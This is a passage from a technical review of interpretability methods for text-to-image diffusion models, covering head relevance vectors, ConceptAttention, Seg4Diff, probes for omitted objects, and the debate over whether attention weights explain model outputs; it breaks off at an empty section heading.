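1. Choose a list of concepts and ten words for each. Park and colleagues drew up 34 with the help of GPT-4o, from Animals ("dog", "cat") to Weather Conditions ("foggy", "rainy").
2. Start generating an image from any prompt. At each head and denoising step, pick one of the ten words at random for every concept.
3. Run each word through the text encoder on its own and multiply the result by the head's key matrix. Keep the key for the word itself and discard the start and end markers.
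4. Compare the image's queries at that head with the 34 keys and apply softmax, so that every image position divides its attention among the 34 words.
5. Average each word's weight over all positions. The concept with the highest average gets one point at that head, and the others get nothing.
6. Repeat for many images, then rescale each concept's points so that they sum to the number of heads.

The sampled words don't affect the picture. As in OVAM, they only show what the image's queries would have matched.

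Park and colleagues ran this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. They generated 2,100 images in 50 steps each, so each head assigned 105,000 points. About half of the prompts named an ImageNet class ("A photo of a ..."), and the rest came from PromptHero, a prompt-sharing site.

Here is a toy version with three heads, two concepts and ten points per head:

| | Points for Animals | Points for Color | Relevance to Animals | Relevance to Color |
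|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Head 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 1.17 |

Animals has 12 points in total, so head 1's relevance is 8/12 × 3 = 2. A relevance of 1 is average for that concept. The rescaling makes heads easy to compare within a concept, but it removes information about how often the concept won overall. Animals would have the same vector if it had won a thousand times as many points in the same proportions.

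The method gives out whole points instead of adding up the attention weights because a plain sum would mostly reflect the heads with large raw scores. Raw scores are larger in some heads than in others, by a factor of up to 8.1 on average. Softmax turns large scores into nearly all-or-nothing weights and small scores into nearly equal ones.

The vectors were fairly stable. When Park and colleagues computed them separately for each of the 50 steps, the results clustered by concept and hardly differed by step. Adding a 35th concept, Tableware, left the other 34 vectors almost unchanged.

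### Weakening heads in order

A high relevance score shows that a head's queries match a concept's words, but not that the head affects the image. To test whether it does, Park and colleagues used *ordered weakening*. They weakened one head, then two, and so on, regenerating the image each time. In one series they started with the heads most relevant to a concept, and in the other with the least relevant. If the vector is right, the concept should disappear much sooner in the first series.

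To weaken a head, they multiply its attention maps for all the words in the prompt by −2 at every step, but leave the maps for the start and end markers unchanged. This is more drastic than switching the head off. In the "dog on grass" example, the output for patch 2 would go from (2.4, 6.7) to (−4.9, −13.3), so the head would push the image away from what the words describe.

Weakening the 11 heads most relevant to Material removed the copper look from a copper object. When Park and colleagues started with the least relevant heads instead, the copper look remained visible until they had weakened 71. They also measured the CLIP similarity between the images and the concept's words for nine concepts, with 30 to 150 images per data point, and found the same pattern. For five of the nine, they tested words that weren't in the original lists. The Animals vector, built from words like "dog" and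 "cat", also worked for rabbits and frogs.

As a control, they weakened the heads in three random orders. They scored each ordering by the area between its two similarity curves (one for each direction), which should be near zero if the ordering is uninformative. Over six concepts, the relevance ordering averaged 10.1 and the random ones 0.6. The scores varied a lot, though. For Geometric Patterns, the relevance ordering scored 14.8 and the best random one 4.3, a convincing gap, but for Material the scores were 6.6 and 5.9. With only three random orders, it's hard to say how much of the Material result is luck.

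The method also worked in Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 cross-attention heads. Weakening the heads most relevant to Furniture first removed a sofa after 211 heads, while starting with the least relevant took 711. A more demanding test used the prompt "a plastic car melting" and an added concept for physical and chemical processes. Weakening the process heads removed the melting first and left the car, whereas weakening the Vehicles heads removed the car first and left the melting. This is better evidence of specialisation than the sofa test because it rules out the possibility that the top-ranked heads are important for everything.

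The test didn't work for some concepts. Stable Diffusion XL couldn't reliably draw the right number of objects or the right lighting to begin with, so weakening heads for Counting or Lighting Conditions revealed little. The model did draw Facial Expressions correctly, yet weakening the heads in either order gave similar results. Park and colleagues suspect that their ten words for this concept were too broad.

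### Steering with the vectors

*Concept strengthening* uses the same numbers as multipliers, scaling a word's map at each head by that head's relevance to the desired concept. *Concept adjusting* also moves away from an undesired concept by using 2 × (desired vector) − (undesired vector) as the multipliers. To steer the toy model towards the colour meaning of an ambiguous word and away from the animal meaning, we would use multipliers of −1.33, 2.75 and 1.58. These reverse the sign of the word's map at the first head and amplify the map at the other two.

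Park and colleagues tried concept adjusting on ten prompts that Stable Diffusion often misinterprets, such as "A vase in lavender color", which tends to produce flowers. Human raters judged that the share of images showing the wrong meaning fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. However, someone has to choose the word and both concepts by hand, and the method didn't always work. For "A single rusted nut", it removed the food but didn't produce the tool.

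For image editing, they added concept strengthening to Prompt-to-Prompt. Raters preferred the results to those of the next-best method by 2.4 to 1 for image styles and 2.5 to 1 for weather. CLIP similarity to the new prompt was 4.2% and 9.9% higher than the best competitor's. However, their version also stops copying the old word's map onto the new word. Liu and colleagues found that such maps can carry over the old colour, so some of the gain may come from this change rather than from choosing heads.

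The gains for prompts with several objects were smaller. Park and colleagues weighted the maps in *Attend-and-Excite* by head relevance and tested prompts with two animals, with or without colours. Scores for how well the image matched the prompt rose by 2.3% to 6.3%. For two animals without colours, similarity to the full prompt was 0.300 for plain Stable Diffusion, 0.354 with *Attend-and-Excite* and 0.370 with the weighting added, so *Attend-and-Excite* alone produced most of the improvement.

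### Averaging only the relevant heads

If some heads specialise in animals, leaving out the other heads should improve a map for "monkey". In their 2026 follow-up, Park and colleagues averaged the maps from the 30 heads most relevant to Animals and compared the result with DAAM on 100 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of ten animals. The table gives mIoU in per cent at three thresholds.

| Heads averaged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
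|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The gap of 16 points between the most and least relevant heads at a threshold of 0.4 suggests that the ranking reflects a real difference between heads. The evidence for an advantage over DAAM is much weaker. At that threshold, using either 20 or 40 heads did worse than DAAM, and Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same benchmark on which they report the improvement. A fair comparison would choose the number of heads on one set of images and test it on another, ideally with more than animals. The 30 least relevant heads still reached 61.7, so heads that rarely favour Animals over the other 33 concepts can still locate a monkey quite well when "monkey" is in the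 prompt.

Selective averaging may be more useful for diagnosing mistakes. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both, because DAAM can't separate two meanings that share a word. The map from the 30 Animals heads covered only the animal, and the map from the 30 Electronics heads covered only the device. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the separation works.

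### Heads with several roles

The list of concepts is fixed in advance, and every point must go to a concept on it. If a head mainly responds to symmetry, for example, its points will go to whichever listed concepts are closest, perhaps Shape or Geometric Patterns. A researcher could not tell from the vectors that the best label was missing.

Giving each point to a single winner can also hide a head's response to other concepts. If a head always gives Color an average weight of 0.40, Material 0.35, and every other concept much less, Color gets every point and Material gets none, although the head responds to both almost equally. Because the words are chosen randomly, Material will sometimes win with an unusually good word, but a consistent runner-up can still end up with a relevance near zero.

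The vectors also ignore what a head writes, since they depend only on its queries and keys. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied the writing side in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They combine each head's value and output matrices into one matrix and factor it as UΣVᵀ (a singular value decomposition). This splits the head into separate channels, each of which detects one direction in the text embedding and writes one direction into the image's vectors. A head's response to a concept is

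ρ = ‖(c₁ − c₀)UΣ‖

where c₁ is the average embedding of a prompt such as "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and c₀ that of "a mountain".

Some heads responded strongly to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso alike, but through different channels for each painter. A single relevance score for Image Style would be accurate for such a head but would not show these differences. Removing the 15% to 20% of channels most associated with a concept eliminated it from the images, while removing more than 30% could damage image quality. Unlike head relevance, Bae and colleagues' score does not measure whether the head attends to the words.

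Some behaviours may depend on many heads. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) examined how one concept in a prompt crowds out another. Its experiments, which suppressed up to three heads at a time, suggest that this effect is spread over many heads, whereas the reproduction of memorised training images tends to depend on a few.

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1 and XL both use cross-attention, and nobody appears to have repeated the exact procedure on a joint-attention transformer. It wouldn't transfer directly, because word embeddings in a joint-attention transformer change from block to block, so a researcher couldn't encode "dog" once and compare it with every head.

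The closest test is in *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies FLUX.1-dev, a model with 57 blocks of 24 attention heads each. It measures a head's sensitivity to a word in the prompt by averaging the highest 5% of the attention weights that image positions give that word. Across 1,500 prompts covering 100 kinds of object, the most sensitive 5% of heads accounted for 78.2% of the total sensitivity. For one prompt containing "nude", setting that word's weights to zero in the most sensitive 5% of heads removed the nudity, but setting them to zero in the least sensitive 99% did not.

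This resembles ordered weakening, but the ranking is based on attention to the word itself. If the top 5% of heads hold most of the attention, blocking them removes most of the word's direct route into the image, whether or not those heads specialise in nudity. The pattern of sensitivities across heads is more relevant to specialisation, because it identified the object class with 98.7% accuracy. That accuracy could partly reflect the particular word used for each class, so a test with synonyms would help. Zhang and colleagues' safety filter, which uses these patterns, also worked on Qwen-Image, cutting the number of sexual images to 38% of the original. However, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that objects in Qwen-Image kept their identity without the heads that attended most to the prompt's words.

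Other work chooses heads without using attention weights. In *HeadRouter*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the outputs of heads across 4,000 pairs of prompts that differed in one of eight respects, such as colour or style. Dropping the most sensitive head noticeably changed the corresponding attribute, and swapping its output between two images transferred the attribute to some degree. In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) disrupted one head at a time in Stable Diffusion 3 and steered generation away from the disrupted prediction. Doing this with one head consistently slanted the image, while using others made it darker or bluer. The most useful heads were spread across layers, with less than 12% of them in any one layer. Some heads produced a style even with an empty prompt, but others did so only when the prompt named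 the style, perhaps because they have several roles. Heads also specialise in models that generate text. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) could suppress or enhance a concept in these models' output by editing as few as 1% of the heads.

What a head does can also depend on the text encoder, so the list of heads that respond to a concept can be quite different for two generators of the same design. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators with cross-attention on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". When each word had a fixed random embedding, one head read the spatial relation and another read the shape. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words reduced spatial accuracy from 67% to 33%, and blocking the second's access to the shape words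 reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. With T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information between words, the generator learned the task about equally well but read the relation and the object from a single token.

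## Locating concepts in transformers that process text and image tokens together

OVAM and the head relevance vectors both rely on every layer receiving the same text embeddings. In a joint-attention transformer such as Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, each block updates the text tokens, so a new word's embedding straight from the text encoder doesn't match the input that later blocks normally receive. Adding the word to the prompt would solve this but would also change the image. Text and image tokens also share a softmax, so a low weight on "dog" may just mean that the patch is attending more to neighbouring patches.

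### The four blocks of the attention matrix

Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, split the matrix by modality. With image tokens (i) before text tokens (t), the scores are

QKᵀ = [ Q_i K_iᵀ, Q_i K_tᵀ ; Q_t K_iᵀ, Q_t K_tᵀ ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens (77 from CLIP and 256 from T5), so each head computes a matrix of 4,429 by 4,429.

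| Block | Queries | Keys | Size | What it mostly shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to image | image | image | 4,096 × 4,096 | Layout and geometry |
| Image to text | image | text | 4,096 × 333 | Which words each patch reads |
| Text to image | text | image | 333 × 4,096 | Which patches each word reads |
| Text to text | text | text | 333 × 333 | Mostly each token reading itself |

The names of these blocks differ between papers. The table follows *Seg4Diff*, in which "image to text" (I2T) means that the image supplies the queries. Shin and colleagues use the opposite order, so their "T2I" is the same block as *Seg4Diff*'s "I2T".

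To see what the blocks do, Shin and colleagues copied attention from a run with the prompt "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain" into a run with an empty prompt. Copying the image-to-image block alone preserved the layout and geometry, while copying the text-to-text block made almost no difference.

Both mixed blocks link words to places, but the image-to-text block gives better maps. Suppose the sky covers 2,000 patches. In the image-to-text block, each patch's weights add up to 1, so all 2,000 patches could put half their weight on "sky". In the text-to-image block, the word "sky" has a single total of 1 to divide across the whole picture, so its average weight on a sky patch can't exceed 0.0005. Rescaling the map would fix the small numbers, but a few strongly matching patches can still take most of the total. Shin and colleagues and *Seg4Diff* both found that text-to-image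 maps tended to be weaker or to cover only part of the object.

The image-to-text block plays the same role as the old cross-attention, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two as equivalent, but much of the block's attention can go to tokens that aren't words from the prompt. In Qwen-Image, for example, *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* found that 76% of this attention went to five formatting tokens when the prompts were short.

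Editing images by copying attention maps, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, also becomes awkward. T5 splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one, so the columns of the two prompts' maps no longer line up. Shin and colleagues instead copy only the image's queries and keys, during the first 20% of the denoising steps. This keeps the original layout without matching words between prompts.

They also found that the maps become noisier as the models get larger. To address this, they scored every transformer block on 100 prompts, using outlines from a segmentation model, and kept the best five. In Flux.1-dev these were blocks 11, 50, 18, 13 and 10. After they smoothed the maps, the best five were 18, 17, 12, 14 and 11. Some of the noisy maps evidently showed the right location before smoothing, so a ranking of blocks depends partly on how the maps are cleaned up.

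### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, found a way to add words without changing the picture. They run a set of extra *concept tokens* alongside the prompt. These tokens read the image, but neither the image nor the prompt can read them. The method needs no training:

1. Choose some one-word concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "grass", and encode each with T5.
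2. At each layer, compute the concepts' queries, keys and values with the matrices that the model uses for the prompt.
3. Let the image and prompt tokens attend to each other as usual, which gives each image patch an output vector o_x.
4. Let the concepts attend to the image patches and to one another. Their outputs are o_c = softmax(q_c k_xcᵀ) v_xc, where k_xc and v_xc hold the keys and values of both the patches and the concepts.
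5. Update the concept tokens with the layer's remaining text weights, so that they are ready for the next layer.
6. Take the dot product of every patch's output with every concept's output, and apply softmax over the concepts: softmax(o_x o_cᵀ). Average the resulting maps over layers.

Step 5 handles the changing text embeddings by putting the concepts through the same sequence of updates as the prompt's words. Step 6 compares the information that the patch and the concept have each gathered, instead of using attention weights.

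For example, suppose each output is two numbers: (2, 0) for patch 1, (1, 1.5) for patch 2, (1.5, 0) for "dog" and (0, 2) for "grass". Patch 1's dot products with "dog" and "grass" are 3 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.95 and 0.05. Patch 2's dot products are 1.5 and 3, which become 0.18 and 0.82.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which the objects' outlines were known. They compressed each photograph into Flux's image space, added noise, ran it through the fast "Schnell" version of Flux, and averaged the maps from the last ten layers that keep text and image in separate streams. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276 images, most with one main object. For each image, they supplied the correct class, shortened to one word ("Maltese dog" became "dog"), plus background concepts such as "grass" and "sky", and marked every patch that scored above the image's mean. For Pascal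 VOC images with several classes, they instead labelled each patch with its highest-scoring concept. The table shows mIoU in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (Flux) | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Raw attention (Flux) | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM (Stable Diffusion XL) | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| TextSpan (CLIP) | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
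| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |

ConceptAttention came first in every column, and its lead over the raw maps was largest when the method had to tell classes apart. But on ImageNet-Segmentation, it was less than two points ahead of DINO, an image encoder that uses no text. When a picture has one prominent object, finding that object is most of the task, so a method can do well without using the meaning of a word like "dog". Images with several classes are a much better test of whether a method uses what the words mean.

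The comparison with raw Flux attention may also slightly overstate ConceptAttention's advantage. The formula Helbling and colleagues give for the raw maps uses the text-to-image block, which matches the prompt's queries with the image's keys and is the weaker of the two sources of maps.

### Which parts of the method matter

Helbling and colleagues varied the method on ImageNet-Segmentation. The choice of vectors made a large difference:

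| Vectors compared | mIoU without softmax | mIoU with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (raw attention) | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Values | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Attention outputs | 65.0 | 71.0 |

The values themselves did surprisingly badly, given that the outputs are blends of them. This may be because a word's value and a patch's value have little in common until attention mixes them. Once "dog" has attended to the dog's patches, its output consists largely of their values, and so do the outputs of those patches if they have attended to one another.

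The results of ablating step 4 fit this explanation. The mIoU was 35.7 when the concepts attended to neither the image nor one another, 34.9 when they attended only to one another, 62.0 when they attended only to the image, and 71.0 when they attended to both. Helbling and colleagues suspect that interaction pushes the concepts apart, which would make their maps less redundant.

Later layers gave better maps than earlier ones, and combining all the layers beat any single layer. The best noise level was in the middle of the range, and the experiments used step 500 of 1,000 throughout. Nearly clean images worked less well, even though they contain the most information. At that stage the denoiser has little left to do except fine detail, which may be why its vectors contain less information about objects.

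Using a single noise level can miss a lot of information. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) trained small decoders to predict object classes and depth from a frozen Flux model, with ConceptAttention maps as one of the inputs. Combining four noise levels raised mIoU by up to 28.7% over using one. This involved training about 36 million new parameters, so it shows what can be recovered from Flux's vectors with training, but not that averaging untrained maps over noise levels would help as much.

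### Maps that depend on the other concepts

ConceptAttention's maps depend on which other concepts the user supplies. In the example above, adding the concept "lawn" with the same output as "grass" lowers patch 2's score for "grass" from 0.82 to 0.45, even though the image is the same. In the real method, the new concept can also change the outputs of the others, because the concepts attend to one another.

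Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, tested ConceptAttention by supplying many class names at once, including classes that weren't in the picture. On Pascal VOC images, it scored 64.5 for single concepts, well below the 76.5 that Helbling and colleagues got with a short list (though the set-ups may differ in other ways). They then applied Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players are the concepts, and each concept's map becomes a weighted average over the possible sets of other concepts. This raised the single-concept score to 76.8. For multiple concepts the score rose from 47.6 to 55.3, and on the harder COCO images from 35.0 to 39.0. They reuse stored vectors for the different sets, so the model still runs only once.

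Anyone using the original method should at least try a few different lists of concepts. If adding "lawn" to the list changes the shape of the map for "grass", the first map depended partly on the choice of list.

### What segmentation scores leave out

As with DAAM, a high mIoU shows where the model represents a dog, but not how it generates one. These experiments couldn't have tested generation, because the images were photographs that Flux hadn't generated and the concept tokens are designed not to affect the picture. If a user makes a map for "dragon" on a generated image, the concept token had no part in making that image, even if the prompt contained the same word.

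The maps are still useful for checking whether and where a concept is present in the model's vectors. To turn a map into an explanation, a researcher would need to change something inside the model. For example, they could remove the "dragon" component from the patches that the map highlights early in generation and see whether the dragon disappears.

### Where text and image align in Stable Diffusion 3

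*Seg4Diff* intervened in a similar way, but on whole layers rather than on the map of a single word. It first used 50 varied prompts to look for layers where text and image align. In most layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the image's queries and keys mainly reflected position in the picture. In layer 9, patches belonging to the same object had similar queries and keys. The values of the text tokens were also unusually large in that layer compared with those of the image tokens, so the same attention weight on a word contributes more there than elsewhere.

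They then blurred the image-to-text attention in one layer at a time and regenerated the images. The blur roughly averages each text token's weight with those of its four nearest neighbours in the prompt. Each patch still attends to the text as much as before, but its attention can no longer be concentrated on a single word. Blurring layer 9 produced images that had little to do with the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly caused minor damage. They also steered each denoising step away from the prediction made with blurred attention, which noticeably improved the images.

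To segment a photograph, the team adds noise to it, gives the model a prompt listing the classes in the photograph ("car mountain sky water"), and averages the image-to-text maps over the heads of layer 9. Each position gets the class with the highest weight. The table compares the results (mIoU in per cent) with those of iSeg, which uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and CorrCLIP, which uses CLIP.

| Method | Pascal VOC | COCO objects | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
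|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seg4Diff*, Stable Diffusion 3 | 89.2 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| *Seg4Diff*, Flux.1-dev | 83.1 | 50.6 | 23.9 | 17.1 |
| iSeg | 82.9 | 57.3 | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| CorrCLIP | 91.8 | 52.7 | 28.8 | 49.9 |

These are very good results for raw attention from a single layer. The comparison with CorrCLIP is uneven, however, because the CLIP-based methods have to choose from all the class names in the dataset, while *Seg4Diff* gets only those present in the image. The method does poorly on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. *Seg4Diff* reports that it struggles with very small objects because it does nothing to sharpen the maps.

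Layer 9 was also the best in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while in Flux it was layers 12 and 17. Shin and colleagues' rankings agree reasonably well. Layer 9 is among their best five for Stable Diffusion 3, though in fifth place, and both 12 and 17 are among the best five for Flux after smoothing. (The papers may number the layers differently, so a difference of one means little.)

The team tested whether sharpening the maps in layer 9 makes images match their prompts better. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 images with outlines, adding a loss that pulled the maps towards the outlines. The effects were small. After training on COCO images, mIoU on COCO objects rose from 62.0 to 62.9, and a CLIP-based score for how well images matched COCO captions rose from 26.06 to 26.23. Scores for spatial relations between objects got slightly worse. The unmodified model had no extra training, so the small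 gains might come partly from the fine-tuning itself rather than the added loss.

An experiment with empty prompts gives another reason for caution. The text consisted only of padding tokens, which fill unused space and have no content, yet individual padding tokens still had maps that neatly covered one object or part of an object. A clean, object-shaped map for a word is therefore weak evidence that the word's meaning put the object there.

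### Predicting a bad image from early maps

An attention map can help predict failures even if it doesn't explain them. *Diffusion Probe* links diffuse early maps to missing objects. It also reports that attention tended to collapse onto one region when the model drew too few objects, and that the map often broke up into several weak spots when it drew too many.

*Diffusion Probe* trained a small convolutional network to predict the finished image's quality from these maps, as measured by ImageReward, an automatic score that approximates human preferences. The study used 15,000 COCO captions for training and 5,000 others for testing, with 25 denoising steps per image. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

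| Maps taken at step | Stable Diffusion XL | Flux | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Most of the information is there by step 5. Maps of attention between text and image also predicted quality better than maps of the image's attention to itself (correlations of 0.76 and 0.61). These correlations are probably higher than a user would see in practice, because the team deliberately chose test images with a wide range of scores, which are easier to rank than images that are mostly about average.

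The correlations also reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, as well as differences between images. A network that detected a hard prompt from its maps could correctly predict low scores without using any information about the particular image. Choosing among random seeds for the *same* prompt removes this advantage. Using the probe to pick the best of ten seeds raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for Flux. This suggests that a good part of the 0.76 correlation for Flux reflects the prompt. The method still saves time, since one prediction takes 0.05 seconds and a full image takes 14.7. Choosing from ten seeds took 43 seconds instead of the 147 needed to finish all ten images.

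### Detecting and repairing a missing object

In a joint-attention transformer, text tokens attend to image tokens, so the vector for "book" might indicate whether the model has drawn a book. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, tested this in Flux.1-dev with prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". They recorded the key vector of each object's token at all 1,368 attention heads, then trained a linear probe for each head to predict whether the object would be in the finished image. They labeled the images with two automatic detectors and dropped the cases where the detectors disagreed.

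Probes in the early layers did little better than chance, presumably because little information from the image had reached the text tokens yet. The best probe, in the middle layers, was 91.0% accurate, and probes on 300 heads exceeded 80%. The predictions also followed the image as it took shape. In one run, the book became recognisable at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and the predicted probability for each object began to rise at the step when it became recognisable. So the probes seem to detect whether an object is already in the image rather than predict whether it will appear.

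Baek and colleagues then used the same vectors to repair omissions. For each head, they subtract the average key for present objects from the average key for missing ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction θ. During generation, they shift the key of the chosen word:

k ← k + α σ θ

Here σ is the typical spread of keys along that direction, and α sets the strength (5 for Flux). The method applies the shift to the 300 most accurate heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. The table gives the share of images that passed an automatic check for the requested objects.

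| Objects in prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| With the shift | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Opposite direction | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Random direction | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 300 least accurate heads | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The controls make this some of the best causal evidence about joint attention so far. Reversing the direction removes objects, and shifting the least accurate heads does almost nothing. However, a random direction also raised the score with six objects from 0.18 to 0.30, more than half of the full improvement, so some of the benefit comes from disturbing the right heads in any direction.

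To test whether the effect is specific to a word, Baek and colleagues regenerated 100 images that were missing an object. Shifting the missing object's token made the object appear in 70% of cases, compared with 14% when they shifted the tokens of objects already present. Neglected attributes also improved when they shifted the adjectives' tokens too, although the probes had been trained only on objects. On Flux, a benchmark score for shapes rose from 0.50 to 0.58.

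Pushing a word towards "missing" makes the object appear. Baek and colleagues suggest that later layers respond to a signal of omission by drawing the object, so a stronger signal produces a stronger response. A simpler explanation may be that all the objects are missing early in every run, so "missing" is the normal state of a word that the model is about to draw, and holding the key in that state keeps patches matching the word for longer. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, and both are consistent with the method sometimes drawing extra copies of an object that is already there.

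Text tokens can also pick up content from an image a user supplies. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studies an image editor built on joint attention by generating images from the text tokens' vectors after they have attended to a reference image, and by intervening on the attention between modalities. It uses both methods to find out which kinds of information about the reference pass through the text tokens and which through the image tokens.

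## Testing whether attention weights show what the model uses

Word maps and head rankings both start from attention weights, but there are several reasons to doubt that a large weight means a large effect. Language researchers debated the same problem in 2019, using much simpler models. They didn't settle it, but they developed tests that also work on image generators.

### Is attention an explanation?

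Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers built on a recurrent network, which processes a text in order and produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the prediction.

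If that were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace ran three tests:

- *Comparison with other measures.* They ranked the words by attention, by gradient (how much the prediction responds to a small change in the word) and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, attention and gradients agreed at 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts.
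- *Shuffling.* They reassigned each text's weights to random words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight.
- *Adversarial weights.* They searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within 0.01. In one negative review, they could shift the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and get the same output.

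Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Suppose "waste" and "was" would each contribute −5 to the classifier's score if given all the weight, and "movie" would contribute 0. With weights of 0.8 on "waste", 0.1 on "was" and 0.1 on "movie", the total is −4.5, which the final layer converts to a 1% probability that the review is positive. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "was" gives the same total.

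Jain and Wallace suspected that "was" could contribute as much as "waste" because the recurrent network lets the vector at each word hold information from all the others. When they replaced the network with a layer that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A joint-attention transformer has the same problem, since the vector at the "dog" position can also hold information from other positions.

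Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the adversarial weights were too artificial. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes attention, so there was no evidence that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They proposed four tests of their own, scoring the classifiers by F1 (which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best):

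- *Uniform weights.* Train the same model with equal weights on every word. For news topics, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so there the weights were doing something.
- *Random seeds.* Train the model eight times and see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes it less impressive that an adversary can change them.
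- *Weights as a guide.* Give the trained weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.753 with the original model's.
- *A trained adversary.* Train a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently.

The adversary's results partly support both sides. On film reviews, one such model had very different attention from the original (a divergence of 0.615, where the maximum is 0.69) but scored about the same, at 0.905. However, the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter, even though another model could reach the same predictions without them.

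Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that their adversarial model has to copy the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as explanation contain errors, and that the part of the attention matrix that affects the output has a causal role. Their view is compatible with much of the original criticism, because researchers still have to separate that part from the rest.

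### Uniform weights in a sound model

Chen, Yu and He (2026), in *Inside the Latent Flow*, applied the uniform-weights test to SAM Audio, which uses a text description to extract a sound from a recording. They either removed the output of cross-attention or kept it but gave all the text tokens equal weight. In 2,500 paired runs, removing the output lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 8.0 decibels and a speech intelligibility score by 0.206. Equal weights lowered them by 4.4 decibels and 0.101.

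Roughly half the benefit of cross-attention remained when the model couldn't choose between words, so a map of the attention weights can help explain only the other half. Someone who just removed the layer would have attributed the whole benefit to the choice of words.

The text also enters SAM Audio through a direct route, which adds a text vector to the model's internal vectors. Chen and colleagues conclude that this route determines what to extract, while cross-attention refines the acoustic detail. But removing the direct route lowered intelligibility by 0.219, almost the same amount as removing cross-attention did, so the results don't distinguish the two roles very well.

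### Where Qwen-Image's attention goes

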